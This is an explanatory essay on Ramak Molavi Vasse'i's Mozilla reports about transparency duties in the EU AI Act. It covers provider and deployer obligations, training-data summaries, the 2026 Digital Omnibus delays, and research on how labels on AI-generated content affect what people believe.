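# Ramak Molavi Vasse'i on the transparency rules of the EU AI Act

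## The EU rules and her two reports

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts strict conditions on systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. For much of the rest, it relies on transparency. People should know when they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made, and businesses that work with someone else's AI should get enough documentation to use it properly.

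Ramak Molavi Vasse'i, a digital rights lawyer, studied those transparency duties while the law was still a bill. Most of her analysis is in two reports. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) asked people who build AI systems how they explain those systems to others. For *In Transparency We Trust?*, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) examined whether labels and watermarks (marks hidden in the content itself) would reduce the harm that AI-made content can do, and they were doubtful.

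Molavi Vasse'i did this work at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, where she led the Meaningful AI Transparency project from September 2021 to April 2024. Mozilla lists her as a senior researcher in its Insights team. She is now an independent researcher and a visiting lecturer at the University of Potsdam, and she advises on AI governance.

### Who owes what to whom

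Most of the duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the company that built the tool is the provider. Sebastian Schrittwieser of the University of Vienna explained in an interview with the programme Studio 2 that private use is exempt, giving the example of someone who generates a joke picture of a family member. The early drafts called the deployer a "user", so the word in those texts refers to the hospital or the employer, not the patient or the job applicant.

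Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applications. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and must give the deployer instructions for use that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, when it may fail and what human oversight it needs. A rejected applicant gets nothing directly from Article 13 and has to rely on other parts of the Act, chiefly the deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them (Article 26(11)) and the right to an explanation (Article 86).

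Article 50 covers AI that the public encounters, and its duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 50(1), providers must build chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. People must learn this no later than their first interaction. According to Schrittwieser, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to RTR (2026), the Austrian communications regulator, the technical solution must be robust, effective, interoperable and reliable. The Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible", and it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The mark is meant to be read by detection software,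 so a person looking at a marked picture may not notice it.

The visible label comes from Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Schrittwieser's example was a property listing with a living room that AI had furnished. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice. Text falls outside the definition and has a narrower rule. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

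In the property listing example, the company behind the image generator embeds a machine-readable mark, and the estate agent, as deployer, adds a visible notice. The website that hosts the listing is neither provider nor deployer of the generator, so it has no duties under Article 50 merely for hosting the picture. For the very largest platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act is also relevant. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh write that its Article 35(1)(k) "requires" prominent markings on deceptive AI content. That slightly overstates the rule, because the article lists such markings among the measures a platform may take against systemic risks.

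Article 53 covers general-purpose models, the type that runs chatbots and that other companies build into their own products. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

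The 2024 report uses the draft law's numbering, in which Article 50 of the final law was Article 52.

| Draft number | Final number | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52(1) | 50(1) | Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider |
| 52(1a) | 50(2) | Mark synthetic content in machine-readable form | Provider |
| 52(3) | 50(4) | Disclose deepfakes | Deployer |

Article 13 kept its number throughout.

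### Where the law stands in December 2026

The duties started at different times, and the legislature has since moved some of the dates. *KI-Verordnung nimmt Anbieter in die Pflicht* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for newly released general-purpose models. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026.

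The rules for high-risk systems in the fields that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and education, were due to apply on the same day, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, whose joint text is dated 18 June 2026. The duties, including Article 13, now begin on 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Missing technical standards were a large part of the reason. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write detailed specifications for high-risk systems, and providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply.

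The Omnibus also gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 extra time, until 2 December 2026, to meet the marking requirement in Article 50(2). Newer generators had to comply from the start. The grace period for the older ones ended a few days ago.

This timetable limits how far anyone can test her criticisms against practice. Article 13 is not yet binding, so nobody has had to write instructions for use under it. Notices and deepfake labels have been compulsory for only four months, and the marking duty has barely begun for most of the generators people use. Much of the useful evidence therefore has to come from experiments and from labels and marks that companies adopted before they had to.

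The maximum fine for a breach of Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The same maximum will apply to breaches of the high-risk duties. It already applies to providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission itself has been able to fine since 2 August 2026.

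The heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices. The European Commission now counts nine of these. The Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had put this kind of content high on their list of harms, and the legislature has banned these systems rather than only requiring disclosure.

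Two further documents explain Article 50, and neither is binding. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 give its interpretation of the article, but a court may interpret it differently, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision. Article 50(7) provides for codes of practice such as the one on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Joining the code is voluntary, but companies that don't join must still comply with the article in another way. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can adopt binding common rules.

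### What the two reports set out to do

*AI Transparency in Practice* came out on 15 March 2023. Molavi Vasse'i led the research and co-authored the report with Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. They surveyed 52 "builders", people involved in designing, developing or deploying AI systems, and interviewed seven more. They sought people with experience in transparency, so the sample leans towards those who already cared about it. Only 19 respondents completed all 48 questions. The answers suggested weak incentives for transparency and little trust in the available tools for explaining AI decisions.

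The idea of "meaningful transparency" carries over to the AI Act. By this, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky mean information that its recipients can understand and act on, for instance to object, to opt out or to find out who is responsible. They treat explainability, the attempt to explain how a model arrived at its output, as only one part of this, along with the system's purpose, the origin of its data and the measure of success it was built to maximise. They warn that transparency done badly can wear people out or give them an illusion of control.

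They also insist that different people need different information, and they distinguish seven groups, from builders and professional clients to watchdogs and regulators. In the final Act, Article 13 serves professional clients, and Article 53 mostly serves regulators and the builders further down the chain. Article 50 serves end users and the wider public, but they learn only that something is AI or was made by AI. The seven groups also include "subjects", the people on the receiving end of an algorithmic decision, who get little from any of the three articles.

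The bill was then still far from its final form. Two official versions existed, the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Council's amended text of December 2022, and the European Parliament did not adopt its position until June 2023. Neither version contained a duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form, and the present rules on general-purpose models also came later. The 2023 report is therefore best read as an account of what transparency would need to work, and less as a commentary on particular articles. Molavi Vasse'i posted a summary of Mozilla's *AI Transparency in Practice* on Futurium, the Commission's online forum, and invited further discussion.

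*In Transparency We Trust?* is much closer to the law. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh published it on 26 February 2024, again with Molavi Vasse'i as research lead. They examine only whether people or machines can tell that content is synthetic, and sort the available methods by audience. Human-facing disclosure is anything a person can see or hear unaided, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken warning. Machine-readable marking needs software to read it. This division matches the one between Article 50(4) and Article 50(2) fairly closely.

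They also describe syntheticity as a spectrum, using an analogy with food processing. At one end is raw material, such as an unedited photograph. Next come light processing, such as a change of contrast, and "ultra-processed" content, such as a photo with one face swapped for another. At the other end is content generated entirely by AI. They are concerned with the last two. The Act similarly exempts standard editing from the marking duty, though neither the report nor the Act defines exactly where light editing ends.

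The report centers on what they call a fitness check, which assesses whether each kind of disclosure would reduce the harms of undisclosed synthetic content. They give human-facing methods a low rating and machine-readable methods a fair one, provided, for the machine-readable methods, that good detectors exist. One of their proposed remedies is a new kind of regulatory sandbox, in which citizens as well as companies would try out a rule before it takes full effect.

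The harshness of those ratings depends on the long list of harms behind them. The list includes loss of trust in media, sexual deepfakes, identity theft, election interference, emotional manipulation by chatbots, damage to artists whose work AI imitates, and "model collapse", the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of earlier models. The Act's preamble gives narrower reasons for the marking duty, namely misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. Article 50 was not meant to protect illustrators' incomes, so a label that does not protect them has not failed at its purpose. But most of the harms on the list overlap with the Act's aims, so this point weakens the criticism without refuting it.

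The report also mixes two versions of the bill. Its section on European regulation uses the text agreed on 2 February 2024, which the authors warn could still change. But an earlier passage defines deepfakes in the words of the 2021 proposal and says the Act does not specifically refer to "synthetic content". The February 2024 text does, in a marking duty that the authors quote some pages later and that covers "synthetic audio, image, video or text content". A reader who stopped at the definition would think the law covered only deepfakes.

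They quote the marking duty as requiring output to be "recognisable" as artificial, but the final Article 50(2) uses "detectable". The change is relevant to their argument because they made their fair rating depend on detection.

When the first report came out, Mozilla announced that Molavi Vasse'i's wider project would examine both Article 13 and the labelling rules in what was then Article 52. The February 2024 report covered the labelling rules, but Mozilla's list of her research does not include a separate study of Article 13. The project ended in April 2024, three months before the EU published the final Act. The February report is her last known public statement on the law, and she has no known statement on the final text, the Omnibus, the guidelines or the code of practice.

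## Duties left undefined: "appropriate" transparency and general-purpose models

Molavi Vasse'i's clearest charge of vagueness concerns the word "appropriate" in Article 13. In 2023, she and McCrosky wrote that the draft would require an "appropriate level of transparency" from providers of high-risk systems without defining it further. The draft's exact phrase was "appropriate type and degree of transparency". According to Mozilla's *AI Transparency Projects* page, her project was meant to clarify what this meant.

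The phrase is still in the final law, though it is less empty than their remark suggests. Both the draft and the final article state a purpose and list what the instructions for use must contain, but neither sets a threshold. For example, a provider has to state how accurate a credit-scoring tool is, but Article 13 doesn't settle whether the bank must also be able to find out why the tool gave a particular customer a low score, or whether a general account of the scoring method is enough.

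### Two questions for any disclosure

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky propose a standard of "meaningful transparency". Information meets this standard if it is clear to the recipient, given their perspective and knowledge of AI, and serves the purpose they needed it for, such as challenging a decision or checking that it was fair.

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application after an AI system has scored her. If the bank writes only that it used AI, she can understand the statement but can't act on it. If it sends a chart of how 200 variables moved her score, the chart may contain the reason, but she probably can't find it. It would be more useful for the bank to tell her that her debts were too high for her income, that it took the income figure from an old tax return, and which department will review the decision if she sends a newer one.

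The chart might suit the bank's own credit analyst. A fixed amount of disclosure would therefore leave some people without the information they need, which is a reason to keep some flexibility in the wording of Article 13.

The letter to the applicant falls under Article 86, which the legislature added after the 2023 report. The article entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This is close to her standard, although the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already used the phrase "meaningful information" for automated decisions.

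### What builders said about explaining their systems

The 2023 study gives some reason to doubt that companies will settle on a good meaning of "appropriate" on their own. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub, Slack channels and their own network. Only nine people gave their location in the anonymous survey, and the two researchers say the results can't represent builders in general. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 55 answers to one question in a survey of 52 people. The percentages are best read as describing the experience of a small group.

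Forty-eight participants ranked 12 motives for that work. Debugging and accuracy mattered most, and legal compliance and audits were cited least. One interviewee reported that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky expected the AI Act to change this, but Article 13 has been postponed, so it is too early to tell whether it will.

Privacy was an exception, with 14 of 16 respondents saying their organisations assess how their models affect it. Only about seven of 15 had assessed the wider effects on people and society. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky attribute this difference to well-defined, prescriptive data protection rules. That supports their case for clearer duties, but the GDPR also relies on the word "appropriate", as in its requirement for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" for security. Companies have had years of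 guidance, fines and court rulings to learn what that means, so an open term can eventually work if regulators and courts define it.

Nineteen people answered a question about whether they trusted the explanations that software tools give for an AI system's decisions. None trusted them fully, 12 (63 percent) distrusted them, and the other seven were sceptical or unsure.

Most such tools work after the fact, building a second, simpler model to approximate the complex one. LIME, one of the best known, makes small changes to the input in a single case, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula necessarily leaves things out. Respondents had seen misleading and plainly wrong explanations, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also cite research showing that people can misuse LIME to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. Interviewees added that experts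 who don't understand an explanation often won't admit it, so the builders never find out.

For decisions that someone must be able to trace, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky therefore encourage builders to consider models that specialists can read directly. They draw on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for this purpose. Simple models sometimes lose accuracy, but less often than many people assume.

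Using an interpretable model is good advice for credit scoring, where the inputs are facts such as income and the number of recent loan applications. It helps much less with chatbots or systems that read X-rays, because the neural networks behind them are generally not interpretable. Even with an interpretable model, someone at the bank still has to write the letter explaining the decision to the applicant. Article 13 leaves the choice of model to the provider.

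Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also warn that disclosure can take the place of accountability. They cite privacy notices as a precedent. The company publishes a long text, the customer clicks to accept it, and any later harm starts to look like the customer's own choice. A bank could likewise give a rejected applicant an explanation and leave her to find the error in it.

They suggest delegating some of the checking instead, as car buyers rely on standards bodies and regulators to inspect crash-test data. This seems sensible for most of what Article 13 covers, and the survey suggests that builders are otherwise unlikely to look after the applicant. When asked what information they currently give to people affected by their systems, only one respondent answered, and only to point out that such people generally can't debug a system.

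### Models without a fixed purpose

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky observed that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, which makes it harder to know what questions to ask about it. With a credit-scoring tool, one can ask how well it judges credit risk and for whom it gets things wrong. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also pointed out that the company deploying a general-purpose model is more likely to have a particular use in mind than the company that built it. They wrote little else about these models, and ChatGPT was less than four months old at the time.

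Of the 14 builders who answered a survey question about reuse, 10 did not share the conditions under which clients could repurpose a system or use it in a new setting, or only planned to share them. The question covered AI systems of all kinds, so the result is indirect evidence about general-purpose models.

Article 53 now addresses this gap by requiring providers to tell the companies that build on their models, among other things, which tasks a model is meant for and which kinds of system it can go into. This information doesn't have to be public, so outsiders can't judge how useful it is. The more detailed technical documentation for the authorities is also confidential. *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* (Dehshiri, 2025) describes two tracks, a detailed one for regulators and a shallow one for the public.

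Parts of Article 53 remain unclear even to specialists. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, finds contradictions within the provisions and between the provisions and the official guidance. It also warns of loopholes around open-source models, non-commercial models and models that another company has fine-tuned.

The public track consists mainly of a summary of the content used for training. The Act requires it to be "sufficiently detailed", which is about as open-ended as "appropriate", but in this case the European Commission has specified what this means. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form for providers to complete. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and that the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

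| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Websites it crawled | Description of the content and sites, details of the crawlers, collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (a lower share for small firms) |
| Free public datasets | General description, with links to the larger ones where available |
| Private datasets | Type of content, and whether the provider licensed it from rightsholders or got it from an intermediary |
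| Its own users | Type of content and the services that collected it, with some exceptions |
| Other AI models | Type of content and details of the models that generated it |

Providers must also describe how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs and how they keep illegal material out of the training data. They don't have to list individual works, because the Commission thought such a list would go beyond a "summary" and wanted to protect trade secrets.

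### How developers have filled in the form

The largest developers were slow to comply in the year before the Commission could enforce the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI and Google, and a short section in Mistral's technical documentation, none of them close to what the template requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) assessed five summaries, several from open-source projects. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The paper found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and argued that if small teams could complete the form without much trouble, well-funded companies could too.

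Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for early August. By December, the same Dublin research group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one. The timing fits the interviewee's 2023 remark that management acts only when it has to.

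The quality of the summaries is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab has so far graded 64 of them separately for transparency and usefulness. Only three got a D+ or worse for transparency, but 27 did for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. The French start-up Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which are far smaller, both earned an A+.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Most providers used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without stating which version, so nobody can look up which pages that version contained. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it used them.

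Developers might reasonably dispute the grades, though not the absence of a list of domains. The group developed its method with support from Mozilla, Molavi Vasse'i's former employer, so the resemblance between "usefulness" and her idea of actionable information may not be a coincidence.

The two questions from the 2023 report can be applied to the template. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on the pictures on her website, and wants to stop it from happening again. The template is clear, since anyone can read a list of domains and dates, but it is less useful for her purpose. Her site is probably too small for the top 10%, so even a complete summary would not tell her whether her pictures were used. The crawler's name would be more useful because she could try to block it, and a summary without the name gives her almost nothing to act on.

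Someone who posted often on a large platform would be better off. Dehshiri gives the example of a summary that lists x.com as a major source for 2021 to 2023. A person who was active there in those years could reasonably suspect, but not prove, that the provider had used their posts. Article 53 creates no individual rights, but the summary could support a request for access to personal data under the GDPR or a complaint to a data protection authority.

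The template is clear but only partly useful, and many completed forms fall short of what it allows. Still, it supports Molavi Vasse'i's complaint about Article 13. When the only standard was "sufficiently detailed", a provider could argue that two paragraphs were enough. A form lets outsiders show which sections a provider left blank.

The template for disclosing training data still has to be enforced. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission won't audit the training content itself but can act on complaints.

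### Who decides what "appropriate" means

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh propose testing rules in a regulatory sandbox with citizens taking part. Regulators normally use sandboxes to let companies try out new technology under supervision, mainly so that the companies can bring it to market faster. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had the labelling of AI content in mind, but the idea would suit Article 13 and Article 86 too. A regulator could show several versions of the loan letter to real applicants and see which applicants understood the reason and knew how to object.

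They also wanted measures of success for regulation and periodic updates to the law, because an ineffective rule can block better ones for years. Their one-sentence recommendation on measures doesn't name any. An obvious one would be the share of rejected applicants who can correctly state why the bank turned them down.

Leaving the wording open is defensible. Since 1985, much of EU product law has set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise more easily than a legislature can amend a law. If Article 13 had named a particular explanation tool, providers might now have to use one that the builders in the 2023 survey distrusted. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh accept much of this reasoning. They praise the Digital Services Act for requiring action on deceptive AI content without prescribing solutions, and they think standards can help developers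 meet that requirement.

The argument depends on the standards being finished, and the most relevant one here is not. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, as under development. Its companion on logging went out for public comment in May 2026, about 15 months after the due date on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first standard to gain official recognition under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management.

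Providers have a general classification of transparency information in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), which relates each type of information to the aims of different stakeholders. Molavi Vasse'i takes a similar approach. But providers can't determine from a classification how much information is enough.

The public also sees little of how the experts draft these standards. Only participants receive the responsible committee's minutes and list of members, according to the Commission's reply in a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The complainant argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so their drafting should be equally open. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission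 to improve transparency. For now, the experts deciding what "appropriate" transparency means work largely out of public view, which is nearly the opposite of what Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had in mind.

Their other proposals fared somewhat better. The final Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, and regulatory learning is among the official aims. But companies use these sandboxes to test their systems, and the Act does not require citizens to take part. The Act also provides for periodic review, with a first report on the scope of Article 50 due by August 2028. The first actual revision, the Omnibus, came earlier and gave providers more time to prepare for Article 13, but it did not change the word "appropriate".

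## Notices and labels that people see

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh rated human-facing disclosure "low" in their fitness check, a term taken from the European Commission's reviews of existing laws. Their method comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which judges public policies by six criteria: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh concentrated on effectiveness and also considered sustainability, meaning whether the benefits would last.

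They call the check "a purely subjective tool". They assigned no scores or weights, so the rating is only as good as the reasons behind it. The main reasons are that malicious people won't label their content, that labels are easy to remove, that a label doesn't undo the harm of a sexual deepfake, and that labels burden viewers and can spread distrust.

Their case on the sustainability of labelling is weaker. They cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics would soon be artificial, and ask how long labelling can remain viable. But the forecast is about the data used by developers and analysts, not what people see online.

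### Missing and lost labels

The point about malicious people is hard to dispute, since a fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice won't announce it. But unlabelled deepfakes would be common even if everyone obeyed the law, because the Act doesn't require labels on many harmless ones. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media have no duty to label them, unless they regularly earn money from such posts.

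The duty can still be useful because it binds advertisers, broadcasters and other businesses that would rather not break the law. It also applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone, so a regulator can act against a company over an unlabelled deepfake without proving intent.

Labels also get lost. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe a fake picture of Donald Trump walking in front of a flag-waving crowd, which his son reposted on Twitter without the original note that it was synthetic. A downloaded video doesn't include its caption, and anyone with an editing tool can crop a label out of an image. The example doesn't show how often labels are lost.

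The code of practice on marking and labelling is meant to make labels harder to remove. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, companies that sign the code must show an icon at the start of a deepfake video, after interruptions and at regular intervals. They must embed the icon in the video or use an equivalent overlay. Cutting out the opening seconds therefore no longer removes every label, though these measures do less for still images.

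### Harm to the person in the picture

The objection about sexual deepfakes is the strongest of the four. A label on a fake nude image of a schoolgirl tells viewers that the image is fake, but they have still seen it and she is still humiliated. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh mention a case in Spain in which more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, received AI-generated explicit images of themselves. They also cite a study that found 96% of online deepfakes in 2019 were pornographic.

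This is a good argument against relying on labels for non-consensual intimate images, and the EU doesn't rely on them. The European Commission states that a label doesn't affect whether content is legal, and that Article 50(4) doesn't permit anyone to make or spread such images. Since the Omnibus, the Act also bans systems that generate them. The objection also has little bearing on how well labels work against deception.

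### What labels do to belief

Experiments can test the effect on deception more directly. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, and a second saw the label "AI-generated" on every AI image. A third group saw incorrect labelling on one in three posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did.

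The table compares the group without labels with the other two groups combined.

| Type of post | Effect of labels |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fewer people believed it: correct rejections rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer people believed it |
| Human-made image, false claim | More people believed it |
| Human-made image, true claim | No significant change |

The first row shows the benefit, which is that 28 more people in every 1,000 rejected a false claim. The next two rows show the drawbacks. The label only describes how someone made the image, but people seem to have used it as a clue to whether the claim was true.

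Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. They believed 41% of the true posts, compared with 43% in the group without labels, and both groups believed 28% of the false ones. This difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it doesn't show that labels do much harm, but it also gives no evidence that they help people judge what they read.

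The increase in belief in false posts with human-made images may be an example of the "implied truth effect". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on this effect, in which people found items without a warning more credible when other items carried one, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy to them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI labels may distract people from older tricks such as a real photograph with a false caption.

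Missing labels caused a similar problem. When the researchers left the label off some AI images, people believed more of the false posts with AI images than when the labelling was correct. This makes the first two objections more serious. An unlabelled deepfake may be more convincing on a platform where viewers expect labels, and Article 50(4) creates those conditions by requiring labels on only some AI images. In focus groups the same researchers held with 18 people, most participants wanted a label on every AI image, partly because they found it hard to decide which ones needed it.

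The experiment has limits. Participants knew that their task was to spot false claims, whereas most people scrolling through a feed aren't looking for them. The researchers also couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. But other studies have found a similar pattern. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites several papers in which labels helped people recognise such content, and several in which labels reduced belief in true claims or increased belief in unlabelled misleading AI content.

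There is less evidence for the broader fear that labels make people cynical. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. Half of them saw a label at the end, with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation online.

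One label on one article can't reproduce the effect of seeing thousands of labels over several years. But if labels readily caused general distrust, a survey of this size might have detected some sign of it. People seem to distrust mainly the labelled item.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also worried that labels could lower the perceived value of both AI and human work. The evidence on AI work is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated" rather than "human-created". In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with 254 people, labels had no reliable effect on how much readers enjoyed very short stories or how original they found them, but readers assumed that the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write.

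The claim that labels overload people is harder to assess. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested three levels of label detail on 105 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The shortest label read "AI-generated", and the longest also described the image, named the model and warned that the picture might not show real events. Participants found the longest label the clearest and most informative, which is some evidence against overload. But they saw only eight images each and had to rate the label on every AI image, so they could hardly ignore it. The level of detail didn't affect how believable they found the images. Every AI image had a label, so the study can't show what happens without one.

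Even a label that people understand may not stop them from spreading the content. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to believe that the content was AI-made but didn't significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. If a video does harm by going viral, a label that doesn't reduce sharing does little to limit that harm. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites other studies in which engagement with labelled content fell. Lower engagement could slow the spread of deepfakes, but it would also give honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

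### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

A chatbot notice is simpler than a label on a picture because one sentence can tell a caller that the voice on the phone is artificial. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh considered spoken notices "particularly suited" to human-like chatbots and gave the example of a voice that says "I am a chatbot" when a call begins. They rated human-facing methods as a group, so their "low" rating doesn't reflect this more favourable view.

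Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also describe a harm that such a notice may not prevent. People can become emotionally attached to artificial characters, and they mention reports that one chatbot urged a man to take his own life and that another encouraged a man to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. They don't suggest that either man mistook the chatbot for a human. Someone who downloads a companion app usually knows that the companion is artificial, so a notice at the start of the conversation adds no new information, and the person can still become attached to the companion.

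A reminder might still have some effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it. So being told outright can apparently matter even to people who had half guessed. But suspecting something is different from knowing it, and reducing trust in an experiment is very different from loosening an attachment that has grown over months.

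The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. But it thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments, such as with AI companions, and for children, people in distress and people seeking financial or health advice. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The Commission doesn't offer evidence that reminders reduce attachment, and elsewhere it warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often.

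Molavi Vasse'i's idea of meaningful transparency includes telling people what a system was built to maximise. Article 50(1) does not require this, but it seems a more useful disclosure. A lonely user who learned that the developer had tuned a companion to keep her talking for as long as possible would have a reason to treat its affection differently.

The Act makes an exception where, given the circumstances, it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt in the particular case, and knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough. A broader reading could have created a large loophole, since almost everyone now knows that. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a character in a single-player game if it is clear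 to all players that the computer controls it. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

Providers also can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and its users may include children, elderly people or others for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. A companion app open to everyone therefore needs a notice, even if most of its users would find it superfluous. This seems reasonable, because the notice takes most users a few seconds to read and may protect a child from a serious misunderstanding, although it doesn't address users' attachment to the app.

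### What counts as a deepfake

For images, it is hard to decide when the duty to label begins. The 2024 report's scale of syntheticity measures how much something has been processed, while the Act's definition of a deepfake depends on whether the result could pass for something real. The two often lead to the same result, but they can differ, as three edits to a photograph show.

| Edit | Place on the scale | Machine-readable mark under the guidelines | Visible label under the guidelines |
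|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrast adjustment | Lightly processed | No | No |
| Realistic face swap | Ultra-processed | Yes | Usually, if the use is professional |
| AI furniture in a photo of an empty room | Probably ultra-processed | Probably | Probably, but no example settles it |

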